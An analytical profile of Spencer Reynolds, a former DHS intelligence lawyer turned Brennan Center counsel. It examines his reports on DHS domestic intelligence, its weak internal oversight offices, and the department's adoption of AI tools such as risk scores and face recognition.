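# Spencer Reynolds, from Homeland Security intelligence lawyer to Brennan Center counsel

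## Career, colleagues and the work of an intelligence lawyer

Spencer Reynolds is a lawyer who advised the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) on intelligence law and later became a critic of the department at the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. Most of his published work covers how DHS gathers intelligence inside the United States, how its internal watchdogs oversee the department (including its use of artificial intelligence), and how the Federal Protective Service, the DHS police agency that guards federal buildings, handles protest.

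Reynolds graduated from Wesleyan University and the law school of Washington University in St. Louis, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's undated staff biography. At DHS he was senior intelligence counsel in the Office of the General Counsel, where he advised on domestic intelligence, counterterrorism, social media monitoring and other national security matters. Neither the biography nor the author notes in his 2023 reports give dates for that service or list earlier jobs, so it is unclear when he joined or left the department, or which administrations he worked under.

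The dated record begins in August 2022, when Reynolds and Faiza Patel mentioned in *Oversight Reports Raise Questions About Value of DHS Counterterrorism Efforts*, on the legal blog Just Security, that they both worked at the Brennan Center. He was counsel in March 2023, when he and Patel published *A New Vision for Domestic Intelligence* (2023), and senior counsel by October 2023, when the Brennan Center published *Holding Homeland Security Accountable*, by Reynolds and Alia Shahzad. His staff biography also lists him as senior counsel. The Intercept (2025) quoted him that November and described him only as "a former Homeland Security lawyer turned critic", so his present title is uncertain.

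At least one other lawyer, Noah Chauvin, made the same move. According to his Just Security author page, he was intelligence counsel in the DHS Office of the General Counsel, then counsel in the same Brennan Center program as Reynolds, and then a law professor at Widener University.

### The Brennan Center program and its series on DHS

Reynolds joined the Center's Liberty and National Security Program, which campaigns against excessive government secrecy and for narrower counterterrorism powers and stronger oversight. It litigates and lobbies as well as doing research. The reports are therefore best read as advocacy, containing a good deal of evidence selected and arranged to support a case for reform.

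Most of the work discussed here belongs to a series called "DHS at 20: An Agenda for Reform", which looked back over the department's first two decades. Its common argument is that DHS has too broad a mandate, and that its agents have great latitude and little guidance. Patel, Levinson-Waldman and Panduranga (2022), in *A Course Correction for Homeland Security*, dealt with counterterrorism abuses. Other reports proposed a new policy against profiling and federal oversight of fusion centers, the hubs that state and local governments run, with federal support, to share intelligence. Reynolds contributed the March 2023 report on domestic intelligence. The earlier reports were mostly about narrowing what the department may do, and his October report with Shahzad, which came at the end of the series, dealt with who inside the department would enforce those limits.

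Patel was the program's senior director in 2023 and Reynolds's most frequent co-author in this period. She had worked on the department's intelligence office before their joint report, and testified about it at the U.S. Senate hearing *Examining the Role of the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis*. Their August 2022 article responded to an audit by the DHS inspector general, who found that the department had completed less than 30 percent of the milestones in its 2019 counterterrorism plan. The inspector general wanted better coordination, but Patel and Reynolds argued that DHS should first find out whether the programs worked. They named two that they thought it could drop without harming security: its grants and training for spotting "radicalization", and its public terrorism bulletins.

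Shahzad was special assistant to the program's codirectors and did research and citation checking for the March 2023 report before she co-wrote the October one. Rachel Levinson-Waldman discussed both reports and helped frame them. Levinson-Waldman (2023) wrote about a different part of the department in *A Realignment for Homeland Security Investigations*, arguing that the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) claims to pursue major transnational crime but spends its time on routine immigration enforcement. Reynolds later worked with Matt Ruppert on a November 2025 article for Just Security about how local police around Chicago helped federal agents at protests.

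### The department and its offices

Congress created DHS from 22 agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. By 2023 it had about 260,000 full-time employees and an annual budget of $103 billion. Most employees work in its components, the operating agencies such as ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Reynolds's former clients were at headquarters, in the Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which had about 700 employees in 2023. The office collects information inside the United States, much of it from social media, and passes it to police and other agencies across the country.

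Three offices are supposed to oversee the department. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties (the civil rights office), which had 115 staff in 2022, advises on policy and reviews complaints from the public. The Privacy Office, with 49 people at headquarters that year, reviews how systems and programs handle personal information. The inspector general audits and investigates the department and can report directly to Congress, which makes it the most independent of the three. Reynolds considers all of them too weak, and the civil rights office has since lost most of its capacity. Levinson-Waldman, O'Herron and James (2026) wrote in *Reformas para frenar los excesos en el DHS, ICE y CBP* that DHS had cut almost all of the staff who handled complaints.

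### Weak lawyers or enabling lawyers

The department's lawyers tell officials what they have legal authority to do, assess how a program affects constitutional rights and how likely it is to lose in court, and defend the department when someone challenges it. Unlike a watchdog, they have no duty to look for abuses. Their advice still matters a great deal because intelligence work is mostly secret, so theirs may be the only interpretation a rule ever gets.

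The intelligence office works mainly under guidelines that the attorney general approved in January 2017. An officer may collect information on a "reasonable belief" that it serves an authorized mission, meaning that the facts would lead a reasonable person to think so. The missions include countering domestic terrorism, protecting critical infrastructure, and meeting undefined "other threats to homeland security". A request from the department's leadership also counts as a mission. A lawyer who applies this test faithfully will seldom have grounds to object to the collection.

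Reynolds's own experience seems to surface in only one passage. In the March 2023 report, he and Patel wrote that lawyers assigned to the intelligence office have "limited influence due to the permissiveness of the legal regime", and that one of the two authors had "experienced firsthand" this limited influence. They did not specify which, but only Reynolds's biography includes service at DHS, so the remark is almost certainly his. It is a single clause with no example.

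The same passage has a second explanation, which is that the lawyers did object but their clients ignored them. After the racial justice protests of 2020, the department's general counsel reviewed the intelligence office's conduct and described several layers of managers who disregarded serious concerns from the office's legal and policy counsel. The head of the team that monitored social media told staff not to take questions to the lawyers assigned to advise them. Reynolds and Patel added that only headquarters appears to have a unit for intelligence law, so some of the most aggressive programs in components like CBP may run without any legal advice.

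The emphasis had changed seven months later, when Reynolds and Shahzad wrote in a short passage headed "The Lawyers' Role" that DHS attorneys "take an aggressive approach to the department's already broad authorities" and often read the safeguards narrowly. They called the lawyers "crucial" because the lawyers' interpretations set the limits of what the agency does.

Two of the examples in that passage fit the earlier account, in which the rules are the problem, at least as well as the later one. The first is the intelligence office's power to collect constitutionally protected speech when an officer asserts that doing so furthers a mission. This power is in the guidelines, and Reynolds and Shahzad themselves call the provision permissive, so a lawyer can find it there without a strained reading. The second is the searching of phones and laptops without probable cause in a border zone that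 reaches 100 miles into the country. According to the March report, the 100 miles comes from a federal regulation. Reynolds and Shahzad still have a fair complaint when they say that DHS lawyers sanctioned and defended these practices.

### The 2020 monuments guidance

The third, stronger example comes from the protests of 2020, when some demonstrators defaced Confederate monuments and President Trump issued an executive order decrying "anarchists and left-wing extremists". That summer the intelligence office gave its officers a "job aid", a guidance document on monitoring protests against monuments.

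Reynolds and Patel described enough of the guidance for readers to follow its reasoning. An officer first needs a mission, and the guidance appears to have supplied one by treating threats to monuments as a matter of terrorism or of homeland security more generally, whether or not the monument was under federal authority. The officer also needs a reasonable belief that the information will serve that mission. Under the guidance, it was enough for the information to inform an "overall assessment" of potential threats to monuments, and information about lawful demonstrations and speech could meet that test. The guidelines forbid collection for the "sole purpose" of monitoring protected activity, but that ban would not have applied to an officer who could cite a statue's safety as another purpose.

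Reynolds and Shahzad dispute the first step, on which the rest of the reasoning depends. They saw no evidence that damage to statues would ever amount to terrorism or a comparable threat. Vandalism does not become a homeland security threat because it really happened or because the president made it a federal priority, as a defender of the guidance could argue. A rule that let officers collect intelligence on any crime the White House had denounced would hardly limit them. DHS withdrew the memorandum but, according to Reynolds and Shahzad, defended the interpretation in it and never disavowed it, so the department could use it again.

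It is harder to establish who did the stretching. The March report attributes the job aid to the intelligence office and presents it as evidence of how broadly officials construe their missions. The October report describes what appears to be the same document as "legal guidance" from the department and uses it as the leading example of aggressive lawyering. Neither report names the people who drafted or approved it, or connects Reynolds with it. The job aid is an example of weak lawyering if intelligence managers wrote it and the lawyers merely failed to stop it, but of enabling lawyering if the lawyers supplied the theory.

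The two accounts can both be true if lawyers have little power to restrain the department but a lot of power to license its actions. Officials who want to monitor a protest can use a favorable memorandum as cover and, as in 2020, ignore an unfavorable opinion. Permissive rules also make it easy for lawyers to approve the monitoring in good faith.

Some tension remains between the two statements, since "aggressive" implies that the lawyers have a choice and the March remark leaves them little. The October passage also generalizes about "DHS attorneys", although public evidence shows that some of them objected in 2020 and that the general counsel's own review later recommended moving the intelligence office away from short-term threat reports drawn from social media. If the rules are at fault, tighter ones would give lawyers grounds to object, but if the problem is the lawyers' habits, they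 could interpret the new rules narrowly too. Reynolds has in effect hedged by asking for both narrower authorities and the publication of what the lawyers write.

### The proposal to publish legal memoranda

Reynolds and Shahzad asked the secretary of homeland security to release every DHS legal memorandum written or reviewed by an associate general counsel, a lawyer of equivalent rank in a component, or anyone more senior. Under their proposal, the department could black out sensitive operational details. It would release the unclassified parts of classified memoranda at once and seek to declassify the rest. The proposal would cover future legal analysis as well as existing documents.

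A footnote limits the proposed disclosure to legal interpretations behind new or updated policies, programs and systems, and behind the department's dealings with other agencies. It would not cover all communications between the department's lawyers and their clients. This partly answers the standard objection that officials will stop asking for candid advice if they expect it to be published. It does less to prevent evasion. Lawyers could give sensitive advice orally or leave it to someone below the threshold rank, and the department would decide for itself which operational details were too sensitive to publish. Even the monuments guidance might have escaped disclosure, since neither report establishes whether a lawyer of the required rank reviewed it.

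Publishing DHS lawyers' opinions would show whether "aggressive" describes their usual practice or only the notorious cases. This may be the best argument for the proposal, though its authors did not make it. Outsiders currently judge the lawyers by the few opinions that become public, which are likely to be the ones that alarmed somebody enough to disclose them. Memoranda in which a lawyer told the intelligence office to stop would stay in the files.

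Some of what the department does not publish has leaked. The newsletter The Handbasket obtained a memo to all Federal Protective Service staff about defending federal property, and reported on it in *DHS top lawyer says 'no legal barrier' to actions officers can take*. In early 2026 a whistleblower disclosed another memo, in which the acting head of ICE told officers that they could enter homes to make immigration arrests without a judge's authorization. Levinson-Waldman and colleagues objected that the memo relied on an "administrative warrant", which DHS issues to itself. Because the ICE memo went out under an official's name, the 2023 proposal would have covered it only if a sufficiently senior lawyer had reviewed the memo first.

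## The 2023 report on domestic intelligence

Reynolds and Patel published *A New Vision for Domestic Intelligence* on March 30, 2023. They argued that the rules DHS intelligence lawyers apply permit most of what has gone wrong in the department's intelligence work. They mainly criticized the Office of Intelligence and Analysis. They wanted DHS to stop distributing the office's unverified social media reports, tighten the rules and set up an independent office to enforce them.

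Reynolds wrote in a March 2025 Just Security article, *How DHS Laid the Groundwork for More Intelligence Abuse*, of having advised the intelligence office "during the first Trump administration and half of Biden's presidency". The staff biography omits these dates, which would have covered the events of 2020 that the report examines most closely. The two authors did not say whether Reynolds advised on those events.

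### What the evidence can show

The report draws on official investigations, press coverage and more than 25 of the office's analytic reports, which became public through freedom of information requests or leaks. Those analytic reports are a poor basis for estimating how often the office's work is bad, because people request documents on subjects that already worry them and leak the ones that embarrass an agency. Dull and competent reports are probably underrepresented. Reynolds and Patel wrote that "much of the analysis is flawed" based on what they had read, and the proportion across all the office's work could be quite different.

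The sample is better evidence of what the office was willing to publish under presidents of both parties. In a 2013 assessment, the office warned that urban development sites had become a target for "anarchist extremists". Its evidence was three incidents, spread across Canada and two US states, and it acknowledged that they were unconnected. In a June 2018 note, during public anger over family separation at the border, it warned that publishing officials' personal details might lead to extremist violence, but acknowledged that such threats did not necessarily end in physical violence.

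The figures in the report are more reliable than the sample, because they come from official reviewers with access to the office's files. The DHS inspector general (2022), in *The Office of Intelligence and Analysis Needs to Improve Its Open Source Intelligence Reporting*, counted an average of about 1,100 open source intelligence reports a year from fiscal year 2018 to 2021. These are short reports of unevaluated information, mostly from social media. A collector drafts one after finding something that meets a standing request for information. A peer and two desk officers review it, but no lawyer or civil liberties specialist has to. The more senior desk officer then sends it to intelligence agencies, DHS components and state and local police.

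The office issued 366 of these reports between May 25, 2020, the day a police officer murdered George Floyd, and August 24, which was about a third above its average pace. Reynolds and Patel did not say how many of the 366 concerned protests.

The DHS general counsel's review found that finished intelligence products in fiscal years 2019 and 2020 cited less than 10 percent of the raw reports. This would matter less if the reports were useful as immediate warnings, but the review found "at best, anecdotal evidence" that they helped police or the FBI. It also noted that the FBI had complained about the "crap" the office was reporting as threats. The inspector general did list bomb threats to major airlines and a threat to the US embassy in Iraq among the reports' subjects.

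### The piles of bricks

On June 2, 2020, the office reported that anarchist extremists across the country had "staged piles of bricks" for use in major cities. Its source was an anonymous social media user. According to Reynolds and Patel, the office apparently did not check whether the user's photographs supported the claim, where the user was, or what else the user had posted. It also ignored signs in the post that the user opposed the protests. The report called the bricks a "tactic, technique, and procedure", which made them sound like part of a terrorist method. The report went to agencies across the federal government and thousands of police officers.

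The claim was false, and journalists soon discredited it. The NBC News article that Reynolds and Patel cite appeared on June 4, so the office's mistake was failing to check the story, not ignoring a published correction.

The office then used the claim in a finished analytic report, also dated June 2. Its analysts called the reports of bricks "uncorroborated" but included them. They also listed supposed indicators of violence, such as people traveling from outside the area, scouting protest sites and concealing their identities, all of which many peaceful protesters do.

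The office defended the hundreds of raw reports it circulated that summer by pointing to their caveats. It had marked them as "raw, unevaluated intelligence" and "for lead purposes" only, on the theory that analysts would supply the context later. Reynolds and Patel answered that readers easily skip boilerplate, especially under a label like "extremist incites violence", and that many of the police agencies on the distribution list lack the expertise to interpret raw material. They argued that an agency with so many domestic readers should take responsibility for whether its information is credible.

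The bricks episode supports them, because the raw report reached analysts, who repeated the claim. The authors had less evidence about what police did with such warnings. They wrote that this one "could easily encourage" more aggressive policing, but did not show that it had. Reynolds supplied some of that evidence in a January 2024 article for Just Security, *Recent NDAA Reforms Not Likely to Fix Key DHS Intelligence Abuses*, which mentioned that officers at a fusion center in Maine had used the bricks intelligence during the protests.

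Reporting too little can also do harm. In *I&A Identified Threats prior to January 6, 2021*, the inspector general found that the office had identified specific threats before the attack on the Capitol but issued no intelligence products about them until January 8. The inspector general blamed collectors' inexperience and poor training, and collectors also described hesitancy. Reynolds and Patel took the figure of 366 reports from this investigation, but their main text does not discuss its central finding, which is probably the best argument against abolishing the raw reports. They could reply that the reporting system was running at the time and still produced no warning.

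### Portland in 2020

More is known about the office's conduct in Portland, Oregon, than about most of its work, because both the general counsel and the intelligence office reviewed that conduct. Senator Ron Wyden's office (2022) released less redacted versions of both reviews that October. Wyden credited Kenneth Wainstein, who had taken over the intelligence office in June, with reviewing the "unnecessary redactions" and releasing the details.

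Intelligence officers compiled dossiers, known as "baseball cards", on people whom police had cited or arrested at the protests, some of them for nonviolent infractions. DHS investigators reviewed at least 43 dossiers, but Reynolds and Patel could not establish the total. Officers ran names through travel, immigration and commercial databases and recorded passport numbers and immigration statuses. They also collected the names of protesters' friends and followers, possibly "hundreds, if not thousands" of people. OPB's *Newly un-redacted report shows how feds politicized response to 2020 Portland protests* (2022) added that the lists of friends were in draft dossiers and that even the final versions contained some posts protected by the First Amendment. The dossiers went to the department's political leaders, the Federal Protective Service and at least one federal prosecutor.

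The office also circulated three raw reports on tweets by a New York Times reporter and the editor of a legal blog, who had published leaked but unclassified DHS documents. It withdrew the reports later in July. A former senior official told the inspector general that collecting and circulating intelligence on American journalists should not be part of the office's work.

It is hard to say how much of this the rules caused. The general counsel found pressure to produce intelligence that served the administration's political goals. The review also found that all the staff who collected information on "current and emerging threats" had "major gaps" in their understanding of the limits on collecting protected speech. Officers who misunderstand lax rules and work for leaders who want a particular answer might also break strict rules.

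The inspector general's 2021 audit of the raw reporting system found no evidence of privacy violations, although some collectors were unsure whether they were complying with the rules on privacy and protected speech. Reynolds and Patel quoted the audit's criticism of the office's policies but left the more favorable finding out of their main text. That finding does little to weaken their argument, because an auditor will find few violations of rules that permit nearly everything.

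### A Facebook post under the 2017 guidelines

Under the 2017 guidelines, an officer who has met the tests for collecting information needs separate grounds for keeping it and for sharing it. Reynolds and Patel called these multiple layers of protection "by and large illusory", and gave the example of an officer who wants to collect Facebook posts by someone organizing a protest.

The officer starts with a mission, such as countering domestic terrorism. Because violence sometimes breaks out at protests, the officer can say the posts will help assess the risk of terrorism. If that justification seems too weak, the officer can try another mission on the list or cite a request from the department's leaders.

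Officers must also reasonably believe that the posts will further the mission. A hunch is not enough. DHS guidance tells officers to have facts they can articulate, but they may rely on their own training and experience. They may not have to write anything down, since the guidelines require only that an officer "can" articulate the basis for the belief. The "sole purpose" ban does not help the organizer, for the same reason it would not have helped the monument protesters. Officers must use the least intrusive method feasible, but reading public posts easily meets that requirement.

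If the organizer is a US citizen or permanent resident, the officer can keep the posts permanently only if they also fit one of a list of categories. One category is "publicly available" information, so a public Facebook post qualifies.

The officer can share the posts with any government agency, a foreign government, or a private company or person with homeland security responsibilities. The officer must reasonably believe that the recipient could use the information for intelligence, counterterrorism, law enforcement or a related function, a test almost any police department would meet. Officers normally have to mask the names of Americans, but publicly available information is exempt, so the organizer's name can go out to thousands of officials along with the posts.

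The tests for keeping and sharing add little once the officer has a mission and a reasonable belief. A strict supervisor might use those first two requirements to object that violence at other protests is no reason to suspect this one, and Reynolds and Patel wrote only that the whole sequence "seems permissible". But if the officer has recorded no reasons, a supervisor has very little to review. Reynolds and Patel acknowledged that Defense Department intelligence offices use a similarly vague standard. They thought it riskier at DHS, because its intelligence office works inside the country, regularly targets Americans and writes for a huge audience of police.

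The sharing test also depends on the office knowing who its readers are. Alger (2025), in *Sensitive Intel Exposed*, summarized a WIRED report on an internal DHS memo that the Brennan Center had obtained. According to the report, a misconfigured platform exposed sensitive intelligence to thousands of unauthorized users, including foreign nationals, from March to May 2023. The cause was a programming error, but the exposure shows that case-by-case judgments about recipients can mean little on a mass distribution system.

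### The proposed remedies

Reynolds and Patel addressed most of their recommendations to the secretary of homeland security, who could act without new legislation. They urged the secretary to dismantle the raw reporting system. Officers would have to record their specific reasons for collecting information, including any search terms, and justify in writing each decision to share it. They would also have to replace Americans' names with generic labels in every case and stop interviewing people in detention. The office had been conducting these interviews without notifying the detainees' lawyers.

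A new oversight office would cover the whole department, including components whose intelligence programs appear to have no comprehensive rules. Reynolds and Patel used a CBP initiative called Operation Whistle Pig to show why the office was needed. A CBP officer looked into a national security reporter's travel history without justification and later questioned her about intimate details of her life. The government declined to prosecute the officer, citing a lack of CBP policies and procedures on the officer's duties.

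The head of the oversight office would serve for five years and be removable only for cause. At least half the staff would have policy or investigative backgrounds, and they would have near real-time access to the department's intelligence systems. The existing oversight branch in the Office of Intelligence and Analysis, by contrast, had seven staff and answered to the official whose work it was checking. The new office would start with a pilot there before expanding to the rest of headquarters and then the components. The expansion could take time because the department's intelligence enterprise includes the intelligence offices of nine components, according to the Government Accountability Office.

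The design's weak point is the appeal process. A component that disagreed with the oversight office could appeal to the deputy secretary, who could overrule the office after considering its views. The deputy secretary would have to record the reasons and promptly report them to Congress. But in 2020, much of the pressure on intelligence officers came from the department's leaders, and an appeal would have returned the decision to those same leaders. Reporting to Congress would help only if a committee were willing to act.

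A later secretary could presumably also abolish an office that an earlier one had created by order. Reynolds and Patel asked Congress to give it a legislative charter so that the limits would outlast an administration. They also wanted Congress to define the catch-all mission of countering "other threats to homeland security". This request may matter more, because requiring officers to write down a mission still leaves them the same long list to choose from.

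### What DHS and Congress did next

Soon after the report came out, the intelligence office announced that it would separate its social media collectors from its analysts and combine its oversight functions under an officer who reported directly to Wainstein. Wainstein told Bloomberg Government that the changes would ensure close supervision and help with concerns about politicization, while Patel and Reynolds told the outlet that they looked largely superficial. In another Just Security article, *DHS Intelligence Rearranges the Deck Chairs—Again*, Reynolds argued that closer supervision would not have prevented the trouble in 2020, because it came from leaders who directed the collection for political ends. The oversight staff ranked higher after the reorganization but still worked for the person they oversaw.

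Congress went further in December 2023, in section 7324 of the annual defense authorization act. Intelligence officers must now consult the lawyer of anyone in custody or facing criminal charges before collecting information from that person. They may not target journalists who are doing their jobs, and may interview an American only if they reasonably believe the person "may possess significant foreign intelligence". But the section does not stop the office from receiving information from other agencies, police or private companies. In the January 2024 article, Reynolds argued that this exempts most of the office's domestic work, and that the act also leaves the office largely free to monitor Americans' social media.

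In the last days of the Biden administration, the office issued a 228-page policy manual, the change closest to what the 2023 report had asked for. Officers must now write "reasonable belief statements" explaining why information they send outside DHS will further a mission. In the March 2025 article, Reynolds thought this might help "if done well", but pointed out that the detailed instructions are secret and that the 2017 guidelines, with their broad missions, still apply. The manual also discourages officers from focusing on specific Americans on social media, but only as a "best practice".

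DHS then took the manual off its website and reposted it without terms such as "gender", which removed a ban on intelligence activities based solely on that trait. The ban remained in the public version of the 2017 guidelines, so it was unclear which rule officers were supposed to follow. Reynolds saw this as proof of how easily a department can undo its own reforms. By then Reynolds wanted Congress to shut down the office's social media monitoring and much of its counterterrorism work, and to consider moving its more useful functions to other agencies. The 2023 report had recommended keeping the office and regulating it better.

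The Trump administration did shrink the office. In mid-2025 it planned to cut the staff from about 1,000 to 275, according to CBS News's *DHS to cut 75% of staff in its intelligence office*. The department said it had identified "redundant positions and non-critical programs", according to KVIA. The senior Democrats on the homeland security and intelligence committees urged the administration to consult Congress first, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025). Law enforcement organizations and Jewish groups that relied on the office's threat information also objected. DHS paused the plan within days but reduced the office more gradually, to about 500 people by late 2025, according to Defense One's *DHS intelligence revamp would keep it answerable to nation's top spy* (2026).

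The objections are some evidence against the view that police get little from the office, although the groups may have valued its briefings and finished analysis more than its raw reports. The cuts have little to do with the reforms Reynolds and Patel proposed, because a smaller staff can still use the same broad powers.

The House Intelligence Committee privately considered a measure in 2025 that would have barred the office from gathering or analyzing intelligence and left it to pass on what other agencies produced, Defense One reported. The late Patrick Hughes, who held senior positions in DHS and defense intelligence, had taken a milder view. He thought the department should "synthesize and analyze" reporting but not collect intelligence, according to a book review published by the CIA (2025).

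In April 2026 the administration proposed merging the DHS intelligence office with the secretary's office and other headquarters units, which would save about $53 million, according to Government Executive (2026). An administration official told Defense One that the director of national intelligence would continue to oversee the intelligence office. The merger needs approval from Congress, where some members favor a different structure. A bill described by the House Homeland Security Committee would require DHS to change the office from a headquarters-based to a field-based model within two years and have it work more closely with fusion centers and police. It is unclear whether Congress has approved either plan.

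## Oversight of Homeland Security and its use of AI

In the October 2023 report *Holding Homeland Security Accountable*, Reynolds and Shahzad argued that the department's internal oversight offices were too weak to stop abuses. Reynolds soon applied this argument to artificial intelligence in an opinion article for The Hill, *Homeland Security needs far better oversight before it embraces AI*. The article probably appeared in November 2023, because Reynolds described the October report as new and a September audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) as two months old.

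Reynolds and Shahzad worked from public documents, interviews with current and former DHS officials, and the Brennan Center's dealings with the oversight offices. They acknowledged that public information was limited, especially about the overseers who work inside DHS components.

### Why the overseers are weak

Reynolds and Shahzad thought overseers should advise on whether to change or abandon a DHS program before it starts. They also thought that when something goes wrong, overseers should find out what happened, explain it publicly and offer redress to the people harmed.

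In 2022, the civil rights office and the headquarters Privacy Office together had about one overseer for every 1,600 DHS employees. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the shortage, because every component also has a privacy office and some have civil rights staff. But these component overseers report to the head of the component they are supposed to check. Reynolds and Shahzad conceded that this arrangement may help the overseers win their colleagues' trust, but thought it made them too easy to overrule. At CBP, for example, a privacy and diversity office consults other CBP offices on whether to accept the civil rights office's recommendations, and the governing directive sets no standard for rejecting them. CBP's internal affairs office can also send a complaint back to the program office that caused it.

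Former officials said that components could ignore the civil rights office without fear of reprisal, and DHS has no procedure for counting how often they do. The Office of Intelligence and Analysis persuaded senior officials to remove the civil rights office from the review of its intelligence reports. The civil rights office's most thorough reviews are its impact assessments, but the DHS website listed only eight. The latest, from 2013, covered searches of phones and laptops at the border. More power would not have helped in this case, because the office agreed with the agents and concluded that requiring reasonable suspicion would be "operationally harmful" and bring no civil rights benefit.

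The civil rights office also reviews complaints that the inspector general has turned down, and it declines to investigate about 70 percent of them. This figure is hard to interpret because Reynolds and Shahzad did not say how many of the rejected complaints had merit. When the office does investigate, it cannot subpoena documents that a component withholds, and it offers no remedy to people whose complaints prove valid.

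The inspector general usually investigates only about 20 of the hundreds of civil rights complaints the civil rights office receives each year. Reynolds and Shahzad objected that too many of the inspector general's reports dealt with matters like employee credit cards, and that auditors often accepted the department's claims about whether its programs worked. They also cited the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, who did not tell Congress that the Secret Service had deleted text messages relating to January 6, 2021, even though his staff had advised that the law required him to.

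### Purchased phone location data

The report's most detailed example is the purchase of phone location data. CBP, ICE and the Secret Service used "commercial telemetry data" sold by private companies, which includes cell phone locations. Analysts can use it to track people and work out whom they know. In *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court recognized that comprehensive location data can reveal "the privacies of life". Reynolds and Shahzad argued that agencies were evading the warrant requirement by paying for information they would otherwise have to compel a company to disclose.

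For a new system like this, a DHS component first sends the Privacy Office a privacy threshold analysis, which the office uses to decide whether the system needs closer study. If it does, the component completes a more detailed privacy impact assessment, which the office usually publishes. In September 2023 the inspector general found that CBP and ICE had submitted the threshold analysis but used the data before completing the impact assessment. The Secret Service had completed neither. CBP and ICE had written rules for using the data but no adequate means of enforcing them, and the Secret Service had no rules. The Privacy Office let the components go ahead without the required documents.

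According to Reynolds and Shahzad, the Privacy Office already had the investigative powers they wanted for the civil rights office. It can see any DHS record it needs, subpoena files and question people under oath. It also knew something about two of the three programs, because CBP and ICE had sent it their initial paperwork. The case is therefore weak evidence that an overseer needs subpoena power, but much better evidence that it needs the authority to stop a program and the will to do so.

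Reynolds and Shahzad also criticized the inspector general for checking the paperwork without asking whether the purchases were constitutional or useful. This criticism seems fair, although much of what they said about the case came from the inspector general's audit.

### The argument about AI

Reynolds's argument in The Hill runs roughly as follows:

1. DHS has repeatedly used technology and intelligence powers in ways that violated people's rights, and its overseers neither stopped this nor provided redress.
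2. AI could greatly enlarge the same practices, by automatically identifying supposed security risks, capturing millions of faces and monitoring social media.
3. The overseers are still weak.
4. DHS and Congress should therefore strengthen oversight before the department goes further with AI.

Reynolds had much more evidence for the first premise than for the second. The second is largely a prediction, supported mainly by GAO's finding that DHS had used face recognition for years, in many cases without requiring training or having robust policies against abuse. AI might also make some decisions easier to check, because a risk score leaves a record that an auditor can compare with what happened later, which an officer's hunch may not. But this helps only if the auditor can get the records and knows how to test them, which is a reason for the stronger oversight Reynolds proposed.

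The demand for oversight first also came rather late, because DHS had relied on algorithms for years. Patel and Reynolds acknowledged this in May 2024 in Just Security's *As DHS Implements New AI Technologies, It Must Overcome Old Shortcomings*. They proposed a narrower rule, that DHS should not add AI to programs whose value it has not demonstrated, such as its social media surveillance and its screening of people for links to terrorism. This rule is easier to act on than the original demand because officials can apply it to one program at a time without first rebuilding the whole oversight system.

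The Hill article contains two apparent errors, though neither affects the argument much. Reynolds dated the department's AI principles and the appointment of its first chief AI officer to October 2023, but *DHS Moves to 'Master' AI While Keeping It Safe, Trustworthy* (Parisi, 2023) had reported both on September 18. Reynolds also wrote that neither the civil rights office nor the privacy office could demand documents, which contradicts the October report's account of the Privacy Office.

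### The department's reply

DHS promised to test its AI and supervise it closely. Then-Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas wrote that the technology must be "rigorously tested to be effective" and must safeguard privacy and civil rights, according to Reuters' *US Homeland Security Department reveals new AI guardrails*. The new chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, was already the chief information officer.

Betz reported for Fox News that Hysen planned to give Congress an example of AI working well. Machine learning models had flagged an otherwise unremarkable car at a California border crossing for a "potentially suspicious pattern", and agents found 75 kilograms of drugs in it. The models were evidently useful that day, but judging them would also require knowing how many innocent drivers they flagged.

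By the spring of 2024, the department had published a face recognition policy, started hiring 50 AI experts, and given the heads of the civil rights and privacy offices key roles in a task force that reviewed possible uses of AI. Patel and Reynolds replied that these two small offices already had too much work. They also wanted someone other than the chief information officer to be chief AI officer, because the work of getting technology running could easily crowd out efforts to restrain it.

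### Would the remedies catch a faulty system?

In the October report, Reynolds and Shahzad proposed that component overseers answer to the civil rights office or the Privacy Office on operational matters, and that both offices place their own staff in the components. Congress would give the civil rights office subpoena power. The Privacy Office could veto a proposed program or data system on privacy grounds, although the component could appeal to the deputy secretary. DHS would extend its bonus pay for technology specialists to overseers who work on technical projects. Reynolds and Shahzad also wanted Congress to let people sue federal officials for violating their constitutional rights, and to tie DHS funding to cooperation with oversight.

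ICE's "Hurricane Score" rated how likely immigrants it was supervising outside detention were to abscond, based on patterns in earlier cases. A higher score meant more intensive case management and possibly more surveillance. Reynolds and Levinson-Waldman discussed the system in *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, published in Just Security in January 2025. Hysen's team had reviewed the system and found that ICE was not testing its output enough for bias. After more testing, the team concluded that the scores showed no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to continue the tests.

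Subpoena power would have helped little here, because an overseer cannot obtain the results of tests that nobody has run. The veto probably would not have applied, because it covers proposed systems and ICE had been using the score since 2019. It also depends on harm to privacy, whereas the main danger of a bad risk score is that ICE treats someone unfairly. The proposed civil rights assessments fit the problem better, since they would cover existing programs and the department's components would have to comply with them.

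Technically skilled staff would probably have helped most, because the missing tests were the kind of gap that Hysen's team noticed. Hysen found the gap while also serving as chief information officer, which is some evidence against Patel and Reynolds's worry about combining the two jobs, although another official might have been less careful.

The review left other risks open. In the department's public inventory of its AI applications, ICE warned that the system might give high scores to people who were unlikely to abscond. Such mistakes are hard to detect because a closely supervised person who keeps every appointment may have been scored wrongly or may have complied because of the supervision. An overseer would have to compare similar people under different levels of supervision, and the 2023 proposals do not go into this kind of testing.

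### Disputes over the AI inventory

GAO found that the DHS inventory at first listed two uses of AI in cybersecurity, one of which was not AI. The December 2024 version listed 158 active uses, up from 67 a year earlier. In *AI at DHS*, Hysen (2024) said the department was exceeding government-wide standards on transparency. Hysen had also admitted that openness would be a "big cultural challenge" for parts of DHS, according to FedScoop's *AI transparency creates 'big cultural challenge' for parts of DHS*.

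Reynolds and Levinson-Waldman called the new inventory "a significant achievement" but thought DHS had exempted too many systems from its safeguards. Under White House guidance, an AI system affected rights if its output was "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or entity that significantly affected matters such as liberty or privacy. DHS classified only 39 uses as affecting rights or safety. It often seemed to reason that a tool did not affect rights if a human reviewed its output. On this basis it excluded a CBP system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles at the border, even though it exists to help agents find and detain people.

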